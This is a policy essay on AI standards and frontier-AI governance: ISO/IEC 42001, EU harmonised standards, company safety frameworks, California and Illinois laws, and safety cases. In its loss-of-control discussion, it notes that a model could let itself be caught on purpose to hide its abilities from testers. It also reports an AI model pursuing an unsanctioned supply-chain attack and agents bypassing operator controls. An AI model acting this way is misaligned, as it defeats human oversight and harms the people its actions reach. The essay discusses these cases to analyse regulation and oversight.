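To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells a machine-learning system for ranking job applicants must decide which activities its management system will cover, adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible. It must assess the risks, consider separately how the ranking system could affect applicants and society, and choose controls in response. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the company must justify leaving any out. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

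An outside auditor who certifies the company usually reads the documents first and then checks whether people follow them. The auditor might pick one release of the ranking system, ask who approved it, and look for the risk assessment and test report behind the approval. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for how well a system must rank applicants. Suppose one company requires its system to find 60% of qualified applicants, and it finds 62% in the test. A rival requires 95%, measures 93% and releases its product anyway. The auditor should record a nonconformity against the rival, even though its product is much better. The auditor may ask the first company how it chose 60%, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with. The certificate also covers the organisation, so a company can retrain its model a week after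 the audit and remain certified if it follows its own procedure for changes.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The American agency NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, which groups the work under four headings, in January 2023. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. "Map" covers describing the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect, and comes closest to hazard analysis. A company mapping the ranking system might notice that it penalises applicants who took time off to raise children. "Measure" covers choosing metrics and running tests, and "Manage" covers deciding what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead.

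NIST's framework lists outcomes that companies may adopt in whole or in part, and NIST offers no certification for it. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with more than 200 suggested actions. But each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, so a company with a 60% target could follow the framework as faithfully as one with a 95% target.

### How a standard acquires legal force

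The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, although many of its duties start later. Its most detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice. The Act relies on a method that EU product law has used since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Legislators write only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards organisations. The Commission requests a standard and checks the result against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a *harmonised standard*.

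Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system conforming to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each standard will match its clauses to those requirements. Companies may show compliance in another way, but then they lose the presumption. Makers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, without an outside body, so their assessments depend heavily on how precisely the clauses specify what to check.

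ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all the quality-management requirements of the EU AI Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC therefore had their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write another standard, EN 18286 (called prEN 18286 in draft).

The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has sections on responsibilities, data, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It adds explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the introduction, "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, the companies that supply AI systems. An auditor checking whether a company's quality system ensures enough accuracy must therefore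 look elsewhere for the required level.

### Following "appropriate" accuracy into a draft

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum.

A checkable clause would first have to specify the metric. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. A system that rejects everybody is right about 900 of them, so it is 90% accurate. Another system finds 80 of the qualified applicants and wrongly passes 150 unqualified ones. It makes 170 errors, so it is only 83% accurate, but it is the only one of the two that an employer could use.

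The clause would also have to deal with the size of the test. If the system finds 80 of 100 qualified applicants, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 71% to 87%. If only ten of the 100 are over 55 and the system finds six of them, the interval for that group is about 31% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether the system treats older applicants worse. Somebody must also decide who counts as qualified. If that is based on past hiring decisions, the system will score well for repeating the recruiters' mistakes.

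The Commission listed accuracy as a separate item in its request to the standards organisations. JTC 21 at first placed it in a broad draft on trustworthiness, together with logging, transparency, human oversight and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* asked experts in those two subjects to join the work. By December 2025 accuracy and robustness had their own part of the draft, prEN 18229-2, which the committee expected to release for public comment on 11 February 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, describes the framework as "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular domains.

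By July 2026 the committee had rearranged the parts. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, gives Part 2 as "Transparency" and lists no part on accuracy or robustness among the major drafts. The German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a new Part 4 on accuracy, and DIN lists the same date for a Part 5 on robustness. Neither entry explains the change. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary mentions only transparency.

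According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the new part is planned to cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for providers in any sector. It could require the maker of the ranking system to justify its metric, use a large enough test and report results for each age group. But it could hardly set one minimum accuracy for both hiring tools and tumour detectors, so the maker will probably still propose the minimum and defend it, as car makers do under the standards for road vehicles.

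### The timetable

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, shows that the Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

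The quality-management draft went out for public comment, called the *enquiry*, on 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, 15 months after the original deadline, and its legal effect to 14 October. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC announced that "This standard changes everything". It was the first harmonised standard for the Act, and most of the others were still drafts. The table combines Digital Policy Alert's dates with two CEN-CENELEC enquiry drafts, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and with listings in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

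| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Legal effect from 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft listed for January 2027 |
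| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun in August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 |

Meanwhile, the legislators postponed the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that high-risk duties should wait until the standards and other support were available. On 8 July 2026 Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment that moved the start of duties for systems in listed areas, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessment. It also calls for extending a simplified way of meeting the quality-management duty from the very smallest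 companies to all small and medium-sized ones.

### Why the standards are late

The committee's secretariat told national governments in September 2025 that the work was technically complex, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The scale of the work makes the slow pace plausible. About 200 people from 22 countries registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025, and the group on risk management alone was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft.

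In October 2025 the standards organisations tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts and permission to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. If the vote was skipped, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the organisations also postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The law firm CMS noted that several committee members feared the changes would weaken consensus and expected serious unintended consequences.

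These measures provide a rough test of the explanation. When the quality-management enquiry opened, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* listed publication for 31 January 2027. The standard came out about six months before that date, so procedure had probably been delaying it. But slow procedure does not explain why the accuracy text, in the same committee over the same months, had an enquiry planned for February but started again as a new project in August.

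The comparison involves only two texts, and the quality-management drafters could build on ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Annexes to their draft match its clauses to both standards. This advantage is part of the explanation, though, because companies had agreed for decades on how to run a quality system, and the accuracy group had no comparable text to adapt.

Committees on conventional software are also slow. The committee that wrote DO-178C took about six years, from 2005 to 2011, although it was only revising the previous edition. JTC 21 took five years from its foundation to publish its first standard for the Act, and a little over three from the Commission's request. By that measure, the original allowance of less than two years was unrealistic, and it would have been tight even for a committee writing down existing practice.

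JTC 21 had little settled practice to write down. Hurwitz and Lu observe that formal standards are normally scarce this early in a technology's development, when competing designs are multiplying and there is no consensus to record. It is hard to establish how far the committee's members disagree about adequate practice, because the drafts are confidential until the enquiry. In one known dispute over the law, the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and the drafters rewrote it.

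The Commission's checks also take time. The committee finished its risk-management draft in December 2025 and, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. The enquiry draft is dated May 2026.

A more specific obstacle is the lack of measurement methods. BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that good results on some inputs may not carry over to others, as with the pedestrian detector. Luxembourg's list shows that international standards for measuring classification and language systems are still under development. A general accuracy standard would have to refer to such methods or do without them. This explanation fits the record better than slow committees do, but it is incomplete. The ranking system can be tested with ordinary statistics, but its maker has no agreed limit on how many qualified applicants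 it may miss.

Disputes over who takes part in drafting the standards came too late to explain the first missed deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work, and demanded that the experts' affiliations and the minutes be published. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, five months after that deadline. The Commission replied that drafting is a private activity and that its own officials, seven of whom are registered as observers, take no part in it. At a CEN-CENELEC seminar (2026), trade unionists made the related complaint that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Their objection matters more to what the standards say than to when they are finished. Deciding how many qualified applicants a system may overlook is partly a decision about whose interests count, and few of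 the people involved in drafting represent applicants.

### What the records are good for

The case for management standards is that they make somebody responsible and produce evidence. If a 58-year-old applicant complains that the system ranked her unfairly, a company with a working quality system should have records showing which version ranked her, what tests that version had passed and who approved it. A stricter accuracy standard would depend on the same records, since an auditor can't check a limit on missed applicants if nobody kept the test results. CEN and CENELEC designed EN 18286 to work with the other harmonised standards, and the draft has an annex on how they fit together.

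The standard may also help produce the experience its drafters lacked, because it covers monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. As in aviation, somebody would have to compare the reports across companies and change the standards in response.

The defence depends on the later standards arriving. Until they do, a company can claim the presumption of conformity for its quality system while no harmonised standard covers the accuracy of its product, and customers may not realise that the presumption doesn't extend to accuracy. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its legal effect. At that pace, an accuracy standard could be ready by 2 December 2027, when the hiring duties take effect, only if its enquiry opened by mid-December 2026, little more than four months after the project began.

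## Frontier developers' own frameworks and the laws built on them

While the European committees were drafting, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models wrote their own safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that also tests such models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. Legislators in three American states and the drafters of an EU code have built on these policies, so a regulator can now hold a company to its own policy.

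### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A company framework usually starts from a *threat model*, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. For each threat, the company describes a *capability threshold*, an ability the model would need before the threat became serious. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The baseline is what novices could do with the tools of 2021, so OpenAI cannot argue that its model adds nothing to what rival models already offer.

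Before release, testers check whether the model has reached the threshold. They might begin with exam questions about laboratory work, because a model that does badly on these probably cannot help much. If it does well, they need stronger evidence. Suppose 100 volunteers with some training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and 12 succeed, while 4 of another 100 succeed without it. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15. An auditor could check these figures and still not know whether 8 points counts as "meaningful" help.

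If the company decides that the model has reached the threshold, it must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of suspicious accounts and better protection of the model's parameters against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for those that reach the next one, "Critical".

A frontier developer decides which results would matter before it sees them, as a medical device maker does in a change control plan. The FDA must authorise the device maker's plan, but no American regulator has to approve the frontier developer's thresholds.

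### What the twelve policies share

METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
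| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

The count records whether a policy includes an element and is a poor measure of how demanding that element is. Even so, the companies agree most on the elements that leave them the most discretion. All twelve policies provide for updates, but only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests. Without that effort, a model may score low only because the testers did not try hard enough.

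Where companies do set thresholds, the thresholds can be similar. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all included one for helping people with a basic scientific education make a known weapon. Anthropic's threshold was whether the model could "significantly help" such people, and the other two refer to "meaningful" assistance or uplift. The three companies therefore roughly agreed on whom to worry about, but left it to judgement how much help was too much. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while risk assessment is still immature. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical benchmarks. An auditor can easily check a benchmark score, but someone still has to show that the score predicts danger.

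### A standard that its author can change

METR listed Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Two months later, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An auditor who found Anthropic developing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards in January would have had to report a breach, but by March the same conduct could have complied with the policy if a competitor was close behind.

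Boeing cannot rewrite DO-178C when a rival is about to overtake it. But aviation's standards take years to revise, and frameworks need a quicker way to change because a threshold written for chatbots may not suit agents that work unsupervised for days. Anthropic also made its change openly, and the new policy requires it to publish regular risk reports. However, the same company decides both when to correct a rule that testing has shown to be wrong and when to relax one that has become burdensome, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has done.

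### What the laws add

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how they approach matters such as capability thresholds. They must also publish a report on each new model, send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

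SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks. It also requires them to "comply with" those frameworks, so a developer that departs from its own framework can break the law. The law does not require developers to reach a particular level of safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's safety provisions as vague because it never forbids a developer to release a model. The analysis also notes that SB 53 does not require an independent audit, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have required one.

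A duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to word them cautiously. A company that promises to test every version of a model can face a penalty for missing one, but if it promises to test "as appropriate", a regulator will find it hard to prove any breach.

Brookings defends the law, arguing that its standard of catastrophic risk creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". A court can compare a company's promises with what the company did, but it is harder to see how a court would evaluate a promise that was too weak to begin with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to find out about breaches and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

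The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives the best general argument for starting this way: AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes the related case that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but people may be hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by having companies design their own practices and disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. On this account, SB 53 is closer to an experiment than to a finished standard, and it makes sense only if somebody checks the claims and legislators use what they learn.

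The EU code of practice for general-purpose models requires more specific content. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A signatory must define tiers of risk for each systemic risk it identifies, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not reached, so that the company always has a next threshold to watch for. An auditor can check both properties, but the company still chooses where the tiers lie and what it will do when a model reaches one.

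New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes it as the first law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, these are annual independent audits of compliance, beginning in 2028. Because SB 315, like SB 53, relies on the developer's own framework, an Illinois auditor will probably spend much of the time comparing the company's conduct with that framework.

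| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Main duties | What an auditor would audit against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer's framework, though the law requires no audit |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Define measurable tiers for each systemic risk | The code's measures and the developer's tiers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Adopt a framework and report incidents | The developer's framework |
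| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028 | As in California, with an annual audit | The statute and the developer's framework |

### An imaginary audit of OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of the material such an auditor would have. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. Keeping those practices in a second document may limit what California can enforce, but OpenAI says it separated the two because the Preparedness Framework uses its own definitions of risk and doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the statutes.

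Suppose the auditor examines the release of a model that is good at hacking. The framework has three tiers for this risk. At the second tier, the model can, for example, automate a whole cyberattack against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model can reach the third tier by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help.

OpenAI tests the model before release and sets in advance the scores that would suggest it had reached a new tier. The auditor can ask for a dated record of those scores. But the tests only approximate the danger. Some can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and the decision "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The auditor can confirm that somebody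 made and recorded this judgement, but can't say it was wrong without knowing how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This practice would make the auditor's work easier, because it is much clearer whether the tests ruled something out than whether the evidence as a whole pointed one way. However, the framework presents the practice as an example of OpenAI's caution, not as a fixed rule.

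The next decision is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework specifies the size of the harm, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, but it doesn't say what probability of such an incident is acceptable. OpenAI could accept a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a million without contradicting the framework. Civil aviation does set a limit for catastrophic failures, at one per billion flight hours.

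Two of the four risks in the framework are less well specified. One is harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI has no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. That may be right, but a company following the EU code is expected to define tiers for every systemic risk it identifies, so an auditor would have to ask whether the fuller, unpublished version of the framework contains them.

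Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. At the highest tier for this risk, the model is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evading human control. Testers can instruct a model to hide what it is doing and see whether they catch it. But a model could deliberately let itself be caught to conceal its ability, so it would be hard to tell whether a model that was caught fell below the tier or had reached it.

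Many of the clauses that an auditor can easily check concern paperwork. OpenAI must review its framework at least once every 12 months. Its legal department oversees changes, a board committee sees the important ones, and the company publishes them with reasons within 30 days. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it was complying with the law. The company said that a statement in its safety report on the model was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The language may well have been ambiguous, but a company that writes a standard, applies it to its own product and then explains what the words meant has an advantage that no aircraft manufacturer has. Ziosi and colleagues list the required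 level of detail among the choices California has to make early in applying the law, and this dispute is a good reason to ask for more detail.

### Attempts to write down good practice

In the autumn of 2026 several bodies tried to supply what the frameworks lack. On 12 October the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. The institute argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. Frameworks that concentrate on release would miss some of these risks.

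The institute says it wants to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. This reverses the European order, in which the law came before the practice. Another reason for this approach is that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. On the day of the institute's statement, the UK's AI minister told companies not to release a system if they could not "adequately control the risks", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Each developer can decide for itself what is adequate, so few would disagree with him.

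The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was less willing to leave this to the companies. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee thinks that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It also suggests that the UK may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unless acceptable harms and risk thresholds were defined too, such a duty would run into the same difficulty as "reasonable care" did in California.

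American agencies chose a narrower subject. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing. One is to confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and an auditor could check whether a company did that.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to relax the rules on its own.

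Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, according to the report, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The planned body would therefore have no government supervisor, and nobody has yet set out what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

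In September, California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws do more to establish who is fit to audit a developer than how safe a model has to be.

A panel of four experts that Newsom convened proposed to fill that gap. Its recommendations of 18 November include independent testing throughout training, development and release, and baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the proposals, the state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. None of this is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a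 solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. If legislators agree, state officials will have to write the thresholds that the companies have left vague.

### Whether competition is the real obstacle

Some people think this attention to definitions is misplaced because developers already know well enough what responsible conduct is. They should test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft, hold it back if they can't control it and let outsiders check their work. On this view, developers don't do these things because they face competition and because the people who check them depend on them.

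There is good evidence for this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same four measures for frontier developers, including a safety framework, across laws and bills in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's rewrite is stronger evidence. The exception it introduced depends on how far ahead of its competitors the company is, not on whether its safeguards are adequate, so a better definition of "adequate" would not have saved the pledge. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not pay for billion-dollar training runs at a company whose safety commitments reduce its returns.

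Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The expert panel therefore suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside assessors are a detailed example of how such dependence can work. One assessor, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.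 TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but considers it narrower than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Independence is hard to find even among those who study the rules, because the companies want to hire people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them. *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, one of whom has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. These moves do not show that the study is biased.

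The claim that everybody knows what to do is weaker. The policies METR compared agree on headings, but much of the disagreement is about what belongs under them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls its account of current testing a snapshot of a rapidly advancing science. The Forum is an industry body, and companies benefit if people think the science is too unsettled for strict rules. But the AI Security Institute, which sells no models, also believes that developers need new practices. In October it published an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain. Commercial pressure is unlikely to explain that failure, since the institute is a public testing body.

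Companies also sometimes accept costs that the incentive view would not predict. Anthropic has held back the full release of a model it considered too dangerous for the public, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires audits. OpenAI's endorsement is weaker evidence, because an audit against a company's own framework is not very expensive.

The two problems reinforce each other, because vague wording makes it easier for a company to give in to competition, which in turn gives it a reason to keep the wording vague. If California assigned a fully independent auditor to OpenAI, that auditor would still have to decide what "many" critical systems means and how much risk is acceptable. An exact standard with a dependent auditor would do better in some respects, since anyone with access to the evidence could point to a breach. But a company under competitive pressure would have strong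 reasons to lobby for a looser standard, and as long as it writes the standard itself, it can loosen it without lobbying.

The panel's proposal on AI that develops AI would test both explanations. California could require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research, and could cap it. An inspector can measure computing power, unlike "adequate safeguards". The state would first have to decide what counts as automating research, for example whether it includes a human researcher asking a model to write and run an experiment. A company close to its cap would have a strong incentive to argue that it doesn't.

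## Safety cases as an alternative to fixed rules

A cap on computing power is a fixed rule, which the state writes and an inspector enforces. British regulators of dangerous industries often set a goal instead, such as keeping the risk to workers and neighbours acceptably low, and require each company to argue in writing that its plant meets that goal. The resulting document is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

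A fixed rule might require an oil platform to have a fire hose every 30 metres. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, and the company complies even if smoke would fill the only staircase. A regulator who asks for a safety case requires the company to explain how the people on that particular platform would get off it alive. The company may rely on hoses, fireproof walls or a second staircase, but it is not allowed to operate the platform unless its argument is convincing, even if the inspector has found nothing wrong.

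As Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise, so thin evidence counts against the developer. In a negligence suit, by contrast, the family in the painkiller example must prove that the developer was careless, and they lose if the evidence is thin.

Safety cases suit a technology that regulators don't understand well enough to write detailed rules for, and UL 4600 already applies them to driverless cars. Their weakness is that the people who write them usually want a particular conclusion.

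### From reactors to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents made people doubt that obeying design rules led companies to think about safety as a whole. One of the worst was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Regulations made in 1992 then required a safety case for offshore installations in British waters.

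The standard example of a bad safety case concerns the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the duct and the refuelling equipment had posed a serious fire risk for many years.

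BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent case would have uncovered the danger and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as a way to document its safety. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence still accepted the work.

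Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger rather than reassurance. The ministry rejected the idea. Safety engineers now use the term *paper safety* for a case that only confirms what its writers already believed.

### A small case for a general-purpose model

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is information that establishes facts, such as a test result. An *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a developer might offer "no volunteer completed the task" as evidence for the claim "the model is harmless". This evidence supports the claim only if the volunteers resemble the people who might use the model to cause harm,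 and the argument has to explain why they do.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous laboratory task.

1. The developer states the scope, which includes the exact version of the model, the service it runs in, who may use it and how long the claim will hold. An auditor can check all of this against records.

2. "No meaningful help" is too vague to be true or false, so the developer defines it. The model must raise a novice's chance of completing the task by less than 5 percentage points, compared with what novices manage using a search engine. Both the 5 points and the choice of a search engine as the comparison are judgements.

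3. Nobody can responsibly run a trial of the dangerous task itself, so the developer divides the claim into four smaller ones. A harmless task needs the same skills as the dangerous one. The volunteers are at least as able as the novices who might attempt it. The model adds less than 5 points on the harmless task. Nobody will get much more help out of the model than the volunteers did. Whether these four are enough is a judgement, and a critic might say that the developer has forgotten novices who ask the model how to recruit an expert.

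4. The developer runs the trial. Of 300 volunteers with a search engine, 15 succeed, and of 300 who also have the model, 18 succeed. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 4.6, so the result supports the claim. With 100 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from −5.3 to 7.3 and the claim would fail. An auditor can check this arithmetic.

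5. The other three smaller claims need evidence too. Experts compare the two tasks, and skilled testers try to get more out of the model than the volunteers did. How far to trust them is a judgement.

6. A reviewer decides whether a model that meets the definition is acceptably safe. If 1,000 novices attempted the dangerous task, an increase of 4.6 points would mean 46 more successes. If only one person ever tried, it would mean less than a one in 20 chance of one more. The reviewer therefore needs an estimate of how many people will try and how much harm each could do, and must then judge how much of that harm to accept.

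A safety case still relies on judgements, but it writes them down so that critics can examine them. A company that reported only the trial result would be hiding all the other steps in its argument.

### From sketches to OpenAI's training runs

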